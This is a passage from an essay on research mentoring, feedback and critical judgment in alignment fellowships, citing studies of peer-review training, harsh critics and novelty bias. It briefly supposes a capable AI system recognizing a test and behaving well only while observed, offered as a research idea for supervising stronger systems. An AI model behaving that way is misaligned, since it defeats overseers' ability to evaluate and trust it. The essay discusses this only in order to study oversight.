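| Replicate the probe on a newer model | 8 | 4 | −4 | −3 |
| Test the probe on uninstructed lies | 6 | 8 | +2 | +3 |
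| Build a benchmark for unobserved behavior | 7 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Study how people could supervise stronger systems | 5 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Compare the probe with a monitor that reads text | 6 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Interview safety staff about what they would use | 4 | 6 | +2 | +3 |

The newcomer's ratings average 6 and the mentor's average 5, perhaps only because the mentor grades more strictly. Their ratings differ by two points on five of the six ideas, so those five look equally disputed. If we add one point to each of the mentor's ratings to correct for the stricter grading, the largest disagreements are about the replication, the uninstructed lies and the interviews.

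In the discussion, they find that the mentor rated each idea by whether anyone would act on the result, while the newcomer rated it by how likely it was to produce a result. This difference explains all three disagreements. The newcomer can apply what they learned to the next list without the mentor, whereas the scores apply only to these six ideas.

Discussing disagreements is also a better use of the mentor's time. When the mentor and the newcomer rate an idea very differently, at least one of them is probably missing a fact, or they are using different standards. Discussing an idea they rate the same will often confirm what the newcomer already thought, although both may be wrong. If they disagree on three of six ideas, discussing only those three at ten minutes each takes half an hour instead of an hour.

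When a mentor and a newcomer disagree, the mentor will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the mentor picks the better of two ideas 70 percent of the time, the newcomer does 55 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they pick different ideas, the chance that the mentor is right is (0.7 × 0.45) ÷ (0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55), or about 66 percent, so the newcomer is right about a third of the time. Deferring to the mentor is sensible when choosing this month's project, but a newcomer who always defers without asking for reasons will learn the mentor's mistakes too.

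The newcomer can reduce this risk by asking what would change the mentor's rating. If the mentor gave the replication a four because no company uses such probes, a conversation with safety staff at two companies could show that the rating should be higher. When a disagreement can't be settled so quickly, the newcomer can keep both ratings and return to them when somebody tries the idea. Asking a second mentor will help less if both mentors come from the same research school, since they may share the error.

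Another of Olah's exercises makes a mentor's ratings easier to interpret. He suggests interviewing researchers about why they work on their problems, how they choose them, and their "big picture" of research. PhD students often use a meeting with a visiting researcher to pitch their own project, but he suspects they would get more from asking these questions. For example, a mentor who expects dangerous AI systems within two years will give slow theoretical work a low rating. A newcomer who knows about this forecast can judge how much the rating depends on it.

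Olah also writes that a student whose interests differ from their advisor's may bend their ideas into something the advisor will accept. These compromises make the research worse and deprive the student of a chance to develop taste. In the rating exercise, this could look like progress, because the two sets of ratings would move closer together while the newcomer stopped listing the ideas they cared about. Olah recommends either moving to a group with similar interests or adopting the group's interests for a while and trying to choose well within them. He also advises against forcing yourself to work on something that doesn't excite you, even if you think it is more important, so a mentor's rating of nine isn't always enough reason to switch projects.

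### Feedback can make people worse

In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 estimates from studies with 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations compared with no feedback, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Neither chance variation between samples nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain this.

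If the effects are normally distributed around that average and a third of them are negative, their standard deviation is about 0.95, more than twice the average. A program that adds a new kind of feedback therefore shouldn't assume it will help without checking.

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, limited their analysis to education. They combined 994 estimates from 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations after removing extreme values. Among all the estimates, 17 percent were negative. The benefit depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained:

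| Type of feedback | What the student receives | Estimates | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with very little information | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective | Whether the work is right or wrong, and the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information | Corrective feedback plus help in monitoring one's own learning | 42 | 0.99 |

The least informative type of feedback would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, while the most informative type would move the same student to about the 84th. Wisniewski and colleagues concluded that students benefit most when feedback helps them understand which mistakes they made, why they made them, and how to avoid them next time.

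A score of five out of ten for the probe plan, with no comments, gives the newcomer little more information than a reward or punishment. The mentor could bring it closer to high-information feedback by explaining that the plan doesn't identify anyone who would act on the result, that the newcomer missed this because they began with an available method and looked for a use afterward, and that next time they should write down who needs the answer before choosing the method. Only the second and third points will help with a project that has nothing to do with probes.

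The difference between 0.24 and 0.99 probably exaggerates the effect of the extra information, because the three averages come from different studies. Teachers who gave detailed feedback may also have taught better in other ways or chosen tasks that were easier to improve. Journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations, 0.49 compared with 0.36, and their results were lopsided in the way that appears when disappointing studies go unpublished. The average effect was 0.42 in studies with a control group and 0.63 in those that only compared students before and after. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, especially since the confidence interval for high-information feedback, 0.82 to 1.15, is well above the one for corrective feedback, 0.39 to 0.55.

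The analysis is less helpful for choosing between written comments and live discussion. Written feedback tended to do a little better than oral feedback, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Feedback from other students had an average effect of 0.85, compared with 0.47 for feedback from teachers, but the higher figure comes from only eight studies, too few to conclude that a fellow should ask a peer instead of a mentor.

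Low-information feedback can also discourage people. Of the estimated effects on motivation, 21 percent were negative, mostly from uninformative rewards or punishments. A fellow who receives scores of three, four and three without reasons might stop showing the mentor their ideas, and Olah's exercise would then reduce the feedback they get.

Detailed feedback also carries a risk. If a mentor wrongly dismisses a theoretical project, a long, persuasive explanation will do more damage than a score with no explanation.

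### Trials of reviewer training

Medical journals have tested several kinds of feedback and training on people who review research. In the largest trial, which began with 609 reviewers for the BMJ, Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package that covered the same material, or no training (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004).

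Everyone reviewed the same three papers, one before the training, one two to three months after it, and the last about six months later. Each was a real report of a randomized trial into which the researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors. On the second paper, reviewers with the package found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, workshop reviewers found 2.96, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. Even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors.

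Editors also rated the reviews from 1 to 5. On the second paper, the package group averaged 2.85, the workshop group 2.72 and the control group 2.56. Schroter and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.4 wouldn't matter to an editor, and the largest difference was 0.29. More than 80 percent of those who attended the workshop or used the package had expected their reviews to improve, so participants' expectations are a poor guide to whether training works.

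By the third paper, neither the quality ratings nor the adjusted error counts differed significantly between groups. The trained groups found slightly more errors than before, averaging 3.37 and 3.18, which suggests they hadn't forgotten what they had learned. The gap narrowed because the control group rose to 2.71. The third paper's errors may have been easier to notice, or the untrained reviewers may have learned from reviewing two similar papers.

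*Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) tested feedback on people's own reviews, a more personal approach than a day of instruction before any reviewing. Over about four years, the researchers randomly assigned every new reviewer at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to the journal's usual written guidance or to the same guidance plus a mentor. The mentors had been among the journal's best reviewers in at least two of the previous four years. For each of a new reviewer's first three papers, a mentor reviewed the same paper and the two could discuss it by email or phone.

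The 24 mentored reviewers who completed the trial averaged 3.5 out of 5 for review quality, compared with 3.4 for the 22 in the control group. Quality declined slightly over time in both groups. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.6, so the true benefit could have been larger than the 0.4 points that Schroter and colleagues thought would matter to an editor. Houry and colleagues nevertheless considered the trial precise enough to make a missed benefit unlikely.

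The control group also received quite a lot of feedback. After the editor decided on a paper, every reviewer could read the other reviewers' comments and the editor's letter to the authors, and so could compare their own verdict with those of more experienced people. The trial tested whether a mentor adds anything to this, so its result doesn't count against the sixth format.

The mentoring was also fairly light, with an average of 2.6 contacts over the first three reviews, and nobody recorded what the pairs discussed. Houry and colleagues suspect that improving a skill this complex takes extensive, prompt feedback and a quick chance to try again. Journals can rarely offer this, because months may pass between one review and the next. But a fellow who meets a mentor every week can hear on Monday that their plan leaves out who would use the result, and bring a new version the following Monday.

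Scores by themselves have done no better. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had already sent reviewers brief written feedback with the editor's rating of their review, and their later reviews didn't improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines trials of ratings, workshops and mentoring at that journal with the BMJ trial. Across 616 reviewers, the analysis found no overall effect on review quality, although results varied considerably between trials.

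Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, examined ten randomized trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023). It concluded that training may have little or no effect on review quality, except that trained reviewers found more errors, an average of 3.25 of nine compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. These figures come from one trial with 418 reviewers and closely match those for the third paper in the BMJ trial. Cochrane has little confidence in most of the evidence because the trials were small and incompletely reported, and it is unclear whether they measured review quality properly.

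In one small trial in Cochrane's review, some grant reviewers received individual feedback on how they had used the scoring scale, while others received only general information about scoring. Among 41 reviewers, the individual feedback made little or no difference to how much agreement changed. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit, but telling graders how harsh they are may not be enough to make their rubric scores comparable. The adjustment for averages in Olah's exercise avoids this problem because the mentor doesn't have to change how they score.

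More recent work is more encouraging but has a weaker design. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 55 people before and after they each completed two reviews with a mentor. The study had no control group, so the benefit of mentoring is hard to separate from the benefit of practice. In the BMJ trial, the quality ratings of untrained reviewers who completed the third review also rose, by 0.17 points.

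### When the review improves but the reviewer doesn't

Someone can write a better review without getting better at judging research. An experiment at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, illustrates this. According to the Alignment Journal's account, an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, unprofessional language, and complaints that the paper had already answered. It then sent the reviewers private suggestions, which they could ignore, before authors saw the reviews.

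Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 percent revised their review, and together they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the updated reviews 89 percent of the time. If that rate holds for all the revised reviews, about 24 percent of the recipients produced a noticeably better one. This helps authors and takes very little expert time.

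Suppose a peer's review of the probe plan contains the comment "the evaluation is weak". After a question from the AI, the peer changes it to "every lie in the test set is one that people would recognize". The newcomer can now fix the problem. The peer may have known this all along and been lazy, or may have noticed it only because of the AI's question. Even if the question led them to notice it, they may overlook the same fault in the next plan if nobody prompts them.

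Reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer and more substantive comments when they later discussed the papers with authors. This suggests that the feedback made them think harder about those papers, or at least become more involved. To find out whether their judgment improved, the organizers would have to ask both groups to review other papers without AI help and compare the reviews, preferably using papers whose later success or failure was already known.

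The Alignment Journal wants to try private AI feedback of this kind on its own reviewers' drafts, with an editor checking the suggestions first. It also describes Kim and colleagues' proposal to release each review in two stages. Authors would first see only the summary, strengths and questions, and would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper. They would see the criticisms and overall ratings afterward, so they couldn't lower their rating in retaliation for a harsh verdict. The journal considers this intriguing but probably too much trouble for a new publication. Fellows who trade plans could do it in a few minutes, and the reviewer would get feedback from the person who knows the plan best without taking any of a mentor's time.

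A review of medical journal clubs, cited by Houry and colleagues, found that participants learned more epidemiology and statistics but didn't get better at critically appraising research. Similarly, a fellow might score well on a test of terms like "control experiment", "confounder" and "human simulator" but still not notice when a plan needs a control.

Selection can also be mistaken for training. Suppose a conference asks 100 novices to write a trial review, accepts the best 25, coaches them for a month, and finds that they write better reviews than its regular reviewers. People would probably credit the coaching. But if the quality of trial reviews correlates at 0.5 with the quality of later ones, the accepted novices' later reviews would be about 0.64 standard deviations better than the average novice's even without coaching. That is about five times the 0.13 that Cochrane estimated for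 the effect of training on editors' ratings.

Dropout can produce the same illusion. In the BMJ trial, reviewers who went on to complete at least two reviews found an average of 2.67 major errors before any training, compared with 2.11 for those who stopped after one. A fellowship that reports only on the people who finished a review course could mistake a difference like this for an effect of the course.

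For an organization that needs good reviews, selecting good novices may work better than coaching them. But selection does nothing for the novices who aren't chosen, and being chosen doesn't show that a novice has improved. Researchers could separate the effects of selection and coaching by choosing the promising novices first, then coaching a random half of them.

### What the evidence can rank

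The evidence best supports ranking feedback that explains a fault and how to avoid it above feedback that only gives a verdict. Wisniewski and colleagues' results favor this ranking, as does an earlier synthesis they revisited, in which specific written comments worked better than grades. The failed attempts to improve reviewing with editors' ratings are also consistent with this ranking. But most of this evidence is about school and university students, and the reviewing trials didn't compare ratings with longer explanations.

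The evidence on delivery mainly suggests that more intensive methods aren't always better. The self-taught package in the BMJ trial did at least as well as a full-day workshop, and written feedback did at least as well as oral feedback in Wisniewski and colleagues' analysis. A mentor who finds writing easier than talking can therefore give written feedback without worrying that their fellows will learn less. From experience, live discussion still seems more suitable when the newcomer and the mentor disagree about a premise, because neither may know what the premise is until they have asked a few questions.

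There are good reasons to expect two practices to help. Comparing work side by side avoids differences in how people use a scale, and writing one's own verdict before reading the expert's avoids anchoring. But ranking comparison above scoring, or writing a verdict first above only reading the expert's, is an inference, because none of these studies compared the six formats directly and none took place in an alignment fellowship. Olah's rating exercise is also based on experience.

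A mentor with an hour for each fellow could save expert time by having the fellow prepare before the meeting. The fellow would rate six ideas and write a sentence on the main weakness of each. In the meeting, the mentor would spend ten minutes rating the same ideas, half an hour discussing the three largest disagreements, and twenty minutes commenting on the idea the fellow wants to pursue. The fellow would then revise the plan that week and write a paragraph explaining what they changed and why, so the mentor could tell whether they understood the objection or made the change without understanding it.

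## Does practice in criticism make people reject good new ideas

A fellow who hears a mentor's objections every week and critiques peers' plans in between will probably get quicker at finding faults, but may also get quicker at rejecting ideas. New ideas are the easiest to reject because they are usually vague and have no results to support them, and most of them fail.

Suppose a fellow suggests that people could check the work of a very capable AI system by having it teach a weaker model to do the same task, then testing the weaker model. A practiced critic can raise reasonable objections in about a minute. The weaker model may be unable to learn the task, the capable system could leave something important out of the lesson, and the fellow hasn't said which tasks or tests they have in mind. The idea will probably fail, so a critic who tells the fellow to drop it will probably be right. The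 critic will probably be right to reject the next idea too, without having to think very hard about either.

*Negative critics*, a short personal note, argues that if 90 percent of everything is poor, a critic who condemns everything is right 90 percent of the time. It describes a good critic as someone who looks at ten works and presents the one worth having, which takes far more reading.

### What Szegedy's experience shows

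Christian Szegedy complains about this kind of rejection in *Research Taste Exercises*, where he says that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. He adds that a research idea has to be either ahead of everyone else's or contrary to conventional wisdom, and that the contrary kind takes less skill but more courage. If he is right, a mentor's dislike is weak evidence against an unconventional idea, because mentors would dislike the good ones too.

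A small example shows why Olah's warning about survivorship bias matters. Suppose 100 researchers each pursue an idea that their mentors called useless, and five succeed. All five could truthfully repeat Szegedy's remark. To judge the mentors, we would also need to know what share of the ideas they liked succeeded. If 20 percent did, the mentors were good judges even though they rejected five good ideas.

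Researchers can also judge mentors unfairly because bad advice is easier to remember than good advice. If a mentor talks a researcher out of an idea, the researcher never sees the project fail if the idea was bad, but may see someone else publish it a year later if it was good. A researcher whose mentor was right about 16 ideas and wrong about 4 could remember only the 4 mistakes.

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus tells a similar story in the Association for Psychological Science's *Rotten Reviews*. Five journals rejected a paper she wrote with a student about using landmark events, such as a volcanic eruption, to help people date things that had happened to them. She went back to the journal with the least negative reviews, *Memory & Cognition*, and argued her case. It published the paper in 1983, and by February 2015 the paper had 324 citations. Reviewers can reject good work, but we can't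 tell from this story how many papers with five rejections deserved them.

Olah also pointed out that researchers differ in maturity. Suppose 30 percent of an experienced researcher's favorite ideas are good, compared with 5 percent of a newcomer's, and a mentor rejects 90 percent of bad ideas and 40 percent of good ones. The probability that a rejected idea is good is then 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.63), or 16 percent, for the experienced researcher and 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2 percent, for the newcomer. So Szegedy may have been right to want to persist, but a newcomer who copied him would usually be wrong.

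### Harsher or better

Suppose 5 of 100 ideas are good. A critic who rejects all of them is right 95 times but finds none of the good ones. Another critic accepts 20 ideas and is right only 83 times (4 correct acceptances and 79 correct rejections), but finds 4 of the 5 good ideas.

Which critic is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let a wasted project be a loss of 1 and a missed good idea a loss of *M*. The first critic misses five good ideas, for a total loss of 5*M*. The second critic misses one good idea and wastes 16 projects, for a total loss of *M* + 16. The second critic is better if *M* is greater than 4, meaning that missing a good idea is worse than wasting four projects.

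Practice could change the second critic's sensitivity, their bias, or both. In the standard model of such judgments, the critic forms an impression of each idea's quality and accepts the idea if that impression is above some threshold. The impressions of good and bad ideas form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread. Sensitivity is the distance between their centers, measured in standard deviations. It equals *z*(share of good ideas accepted) − *z*(share of bad ideas accepted), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The second critic accepts 80 percent of the good ideas and about 17 percent of the bad, so their sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.96) = 1.80.

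If practice only raises the threshold until the critic accepts just two good ideas, they will also accept about two bad ones, and their sensitivity will still be 1.80. If practice instead raises their sensitivity to 2.5, they can accept four good ideas and only about five bad ones.

| Critic | Good ideas accepted, of 5 | Bad ideas accepted, of 95 | Right verdicts, of 100 | Cost if *M* = 3 | Cost if *M* = 20 |
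|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 95 | 15 | 100 |
| Before practice | 4 | 16 | 83 | 19 | 36 |
| Harsher, equally sensitive | 2 | 2 | 95 | 11 | 62 |
| More sensitive | 4 | 5 | 94 | 8 | 25 |

The harsher critic looks much improved if we count right verdicts, but they are no better at telling good ideas from bad and find half as many good ones. Becoming harsher still saves money or time when missing a good idea is less bad than seven wasted projects, but it does damage when missing one is worse than that.

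The loss from accepting a bad idea also depends on how much work follows. A twelve-week project takes 60 working days, but the fellow with the teaching idea could try a crude version with small models in about two. If accepting an idea means only running a two-day test, a bad one wastes a thirtieth of a project. With *M* = 3, the loss is then about 3.5 for the critic before practice and about 9.1 for the harsher critic, provided the test reveals which ideas are good. A critic should therefore be more lenient with an idea that someone can test in two days than with a full grant proposal.

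A critic who has become too harsh may not notice. Half of the ideas they now accept succeed, up from a fifth before practice, so the change will feel like better judgment. They also turned down three good ideas, but they won't see evidence of that unless somebody else tries one.

### The reward for sounding harsh

People also have a social reason to raise the threshold, because negative critics can seem more intelligent. Teresa Amabile, a psychologist, tested this in the 1980s. The Dish (2014) quotes a description of her experiment, in which 55 students read excerpts from two book reviews in *The New York Times*. The same reviewer had written both, but Amabile removed the name and edited each excerpt into a positive and a negative version. Although the versions differed mainly in tone, the students thought the negative reviewer was smarter and more competent, but also less warm and more cruel.

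The abstract, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, presents this as support for the theory that intellectually insecure people criticize to make a good impression. According to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023), Amabile had found in an earlier article that people gave more negative ratings when they thought their audience had higher status than they did. A fellow who critiques a peer's plan in front of a famous mentor is in much the same position.

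*A Sad Fact of Life* describes an experiment on critics by Bryan Gibson, a psychologist at Central Michigan University. He had 117 students watch a short movie and write a review to show to a partner. He told some to make the partner feel warmly toward them and others to appear smart. The article presents the experiment as evidence that people turn negative when they want to seem intelligent.

Trying to look smart may also affect what the critic thinks of the author. *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes five further experiments by Gibson and Elizabeth Poposki. Students who were trying to convey a trait, such as intelligence, thought the person they were talking to had less of it. They spoke to an actor over a webcam in two exchanges, of 15 and 8 seconds, so they had little to base this on. A fellow who wants to seem sharp in a review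 session might decide too quickly that the author hasn't thought the plan through.

Harsh criticism doesn't impress every audience. Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible*, found that consumers consider negative reviewers less credible than positive ones when the negative reviewers violate a norm of giving positive feedback. A fellow's incentive to be harsh therefore probably depends on the program. A harsh critic may seem unreliable if participants usually encourage one another, but will do well in a seminar where people treat every objection as a sign of intelligence.

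Harsh reviews don't seem to be more helpful, either. In *Pride and prejudice*, Le Sueur, Dagliati and colleagues (2020) scored 596 reviews from ten biomedical journals that publish their reviews. Harsher reviews were slightly less constructive (correlation −0.16), while more detailed reviews were much more constructive (correlation 0.77). Both figures are rough, because the four scorers often disagreed about how constructive a review was. Even so, a program that wants to reward useful critics could reasonably look for detail and ignore severity.

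Le Sueur et al. also scored 46 anonymous reviews that their colleagues had received, and found them harsher and less constructive. Anonymity might make people harsher, or reviewers might tone down reviews they expect to see in print. Fellows usually know who is reviewing their plan, so the anonymous reviews may be a poor guide to how fellows behave.

### Low scores for the most novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on novelty. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, from a pool of 150 proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities.

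Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty using standard subject terms assigned by a librarian. They paired each term with every other term in the proposal and calculated what fraction of the pairs had never appeared in the biomedical literature. A proposal with 12 terms has 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs, so if 33 of them are new, the fraction is one half.

With controls for topic, the author's record and the format of the proposal, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale. But among the less novel proposals, more novelty meant a higher score, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth.

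Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Boudreau and colleagues think experts see more of a proposal's problems, and their analysis suggests that the closest experts were also better at telling the strongest proposals apart. So learning more about a field can make a person both harsher and better at distinguishing between proposals.

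Critics who are equally harsh on every idea do little damage when people choose ideas by rank. If a mentor takes one point off every idea, the top five stay the same. But a penalty that applies only to novel ideas can change the ranking. If a highly novel idea deserves an 8 and loses 2.67 points, it scores 5.33 and ranks below a conventional idea that deserves a 6.

Boudreau and colleagues couldn't tell whether the highly novel proposals deserved better, because they had no measure of a proposal's true quality. Even if very novel research is worth less on average, which they couldn't rule out, rejecting it can be a mistake. Suppose a conventional project is always worth 4, while a novel one is worth 30 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3. An evaluator who gives the novel project a lower score is right about the average. But someone who can test ten novel ideas for two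 days each, and then pursue only the one that works, should prefer the novel ones.

### Bad scores travel further

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, examined how evaluators respond to one another's scores. In two grant competitions at a medical school, 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals. Most then saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could change their own. Lane and colleagues had made these scores up, so they didn't depend on other reviewers' real opinions.

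Evaluators probably lower their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raise them after seeing higher ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Part of this gap may exist because evaluators who gave high scores were more likely to see lower ones, and those who gave low scores were more likely to see higher ones. Among evaluators who gave middling scores and could have seen either, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference that could be due to chance. In the strictest analysis, which compared each evaluator's own reviews with one another, the changes were 0.91 down and 0.51 up.

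In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. When they had seen lower scores, 85 percent of their comments were about the proposal itself, often about weaknesses they had overlooked. When they had seen higher scores, that share was 74 percent, and more of them simply said that they trusted their own judgment.

This could hurt ideas that divide reviewers. Suppose two reviewers give one idea an 8 and a 4, and both give another idea a 6, so the ideas tie. The reviewers then see each other's scores and respond as reviewers did on average in the full sample. The 8 falls to 7.24 and the 4 rises to 4.45, so the divisive idea now averages about 5.8 and ranks below the other one.

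In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators in these cases lowered 40 scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. After the changes, 6 of the 10 leading proposals in the first competition and 3 of the 5 in the second would still have won. Lane and colleagues didn't follow the projects, so the new winners could have been better or worse than the ones they replaced.

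### Looking for the effect of practice

These studies are about how people judge in a particular setting, so they can't show whether a fellow who spends six months criticizing plans becomes more likely to reject a good one. Amabile's students read excerpts once, and the medical evaluators already had years of training.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators' tendency to be harder on familiar research did not vary significantly with seniority or years since graduating. If long practice in reviewing made experts steadily harsher, one might expect senior evaluators to show the tendency more strongly. But this is only weak evidence, because it compares different people at one moment and concerns familiar research, not novel ideas.

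No study seems to have followed newcomers through months of practice in criticism and measured how many good and bad ideas they reject. The nearest is a 14-year study of reviewers at a specialty medical journal, summarized in *Peer Review*. Most reviewers' quality ratings fell over time, perhaps because of cognitive changes, competing priorities or rising expectations among editors. Michael Callaham, who worked on that study, had earlier written in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007) that good reviewers on average stay good for many years, although a modest proportion deteriorate. The two accounts are compatible if the typical decline is slow. Neither measured severity, so lower ratings could mean that reviewers became harsher, more lenient or lazier.

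The data for a better study may already exist. Callaham and Tercier's *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007) used 2,856 reviews that 306 people wrote for one journal over four years. If a journal also kept its reviewers' recommendations, researchers could check whether individual reviewers recommended rejection more often as they gained experience. They could then use the later history of the rejected papers to see whether those recommendations were right.

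A fellowship could measure the effect directly with ideas whose results the organizers already know. Suppose fellows judge 20 good ideas and 20 bad ones before a course in criticism, and a similar set afterward. They accept 12 good and 6 bad ideas the first time, then 8 good and 3 bad. Their sensitivity (d′, a measure of how well they distinguish good ideas from bad) is 0.78 both times, so the course has only made them harsher. If they had accepted 12 good and 3 bad ideas the second time, their sensitivity would have risen to 1.29.

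Fellows who practice on almost nothing but weak plans seem particularly likely to become harsh. If a fellow reviews 40 plans and the mentor dislikes 38 of them, the fellow can agree with the mentor 95 percent of the time by rejecting every plan. Including more good plans would remove this shortcut, but fellows would then need to know that real ideas succeed less often than the ones in the exercise, or they might become too lenient. A badly set threshold for approving plans should at least be easier to correct than a poor ability to tell good plans from bad ones, since a mentor can tell the fellow how many good ideas to expect and how much work it takes to try one.

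### The danger of agreeing too readily

Newcomers can also be too slow to criticize, especially when a senior researcher is involved. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to their mentors, arguing that established researchers have their own agendas and ways of thinking, and that graduate school is the only time when people can try and fail as often as they need to. A fellow who has never found a serious fault in a respected paper may assume that such papers have none, or that finding them is someone else's job.

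It is usually sensible for one fellow with three months to defer to a good mentor, but a field can miss good ideas if everyone does this. Suppose an influential mentor wrongly dismisses a good idea that 20 fellows have all considered. If they all defer, nobody tries it. If each fellow independently has a 20 percent chance of ignoring the mentor, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. When the mentor is right, an average of four fellows will waste time on a bad idea, but if each test takes two days, they lose only about eight days in total.

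Criticism can give newcomers the confidence to do this if some of it is directed at the views of established researchers. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests asking how your own research community's taste has been wrong over the past few years, and where it might be wrong now, even if you aren't sure. He also recommends reading the history of science to learn why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. This reading can mislead a fellow, though, because historians write less about the ignored directions that led nowhere.

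If fellows only criticize peers and treat mentors' verdicts as correct, they could learn to reject unfamiliar ideas from their equals and accept weak ones from anyone famous. Having fellows critique a mentor's proposal, and having the mentor respond, would discourage both habits.

People also go too easy on their own projects. Olah observes that many researchers start on a problem more by circumstance than by choice, then find it hard to move on. He suggests that every year or two they spend a week or two listing the most promising alternatives and asking what they would work on if they were starting from scratch. Someone used to criticizing plans should find this easier.

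### Keeping the good ideas

The writing teacher Peter Elbow proposed a habit he called the believing game. Before doubting a claim, readers try to believe it for a while by looking for situations in which it would be true and for what its supporters have noticed. This differs from politeness because the reader has to work to find what might be right about the idea.

Suppose a peer plays the believing game with the plan to have a capable system teach a weaker model, and asks what testing the weaker model could reveal that testing the capable system couldn't. One possible answer is that the capable system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts, which the weaker model is probably too unsophisticated to do. If the lesson contains a flaw, tests of the weaker model may therefore reveal it. As a first experiment, the fellow could plant an error in the lesson and check whether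 those tests find it. The peer can then go back to doubting and ask whether the capable system could design a lesson that passes every test. The earlier objections still apply, but the fellow now has an experiment to run.

The argument for the believing game is good, but apparently no trial has tested whether it improves people's judgment of research ideas. The game could also make readers fond of bad ideas, so it is best to set a time limit and always spend time doubting the idea afterward.

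A program can also require critics to name a strength and suggest a repair with every objection. AI-Plans already asks for strengths as separate entries. A critic who objects that the capable system might leave something out of the lesson could suggest having a different system write the test questions. Thinking of a repair takes effort, which should discourage trivial objections. But some faults are fatal, so critics need to be able to write "no repair known". Otherwise, they may leave out the most important objection because they can't solve it.

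The evidence for repairs is indirect. Licuanan (2007) cites an experiment in which undergraduates evaluated new ideas in education and public policy by forecasting the resources needed and the results of carrying them out. The forecasts were more accurate under conditions meant to encourage thinking about implementation. Working out a repair requires similar thinking, but the students weren't judging research. Lane and colleagues suggested training evaluators to weigh strengths and weaknesses more evenly, but left this to future work. They also cited evidence that evaluators agree more about a proposal's weaknesses than its strengths, so comments on strengths may be less reliable.

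Taking turns as author and critic would let fellows judge ideas while they are still coming up with their own. Berg found that people who generate ideas are better at judging other people's novel ones, which makes this promising, although he didn't test taking turns as training. Most fellows already have their own projects, so a program would mainly need to avoid having a separate group who only review.

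Researchers have tested criticism of early ideas more directly, and the results don't support banning it. In experiments described in MIT Sloan's *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming*, criticism made people more creative when they were cooperating and less creative when competing. One comparison was between two union members looking for solutions together and a union representative doing so with someone from management. The kind of criticism was the same in both cases. The article advises facilitators to remind people that they are on the same team.

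Fellows are partly teammates and partly rivals for places in an extension phase or for a mentor's attention. A peer who gains nothing if an idea fails can probably criticize it safely from the first day, while a competing peer might do better to wait. But these experiments measured creativity during the session, so they don't show whether delaying criticism improves anyone's judgment.

Lane and colleagues' experiments are another reason to collect reviewers' scores before they see anyone else's, and to use those original scores when choosing ideas. Having reviewers pick the best three ideas of ten would correct for general harshness, but not for a dislike of new ideas. Some funders set money aside for risky projects for this reason. A fellowship could do something similar on a small scale by running a two-day test of the idea its reviewers disagree about most.
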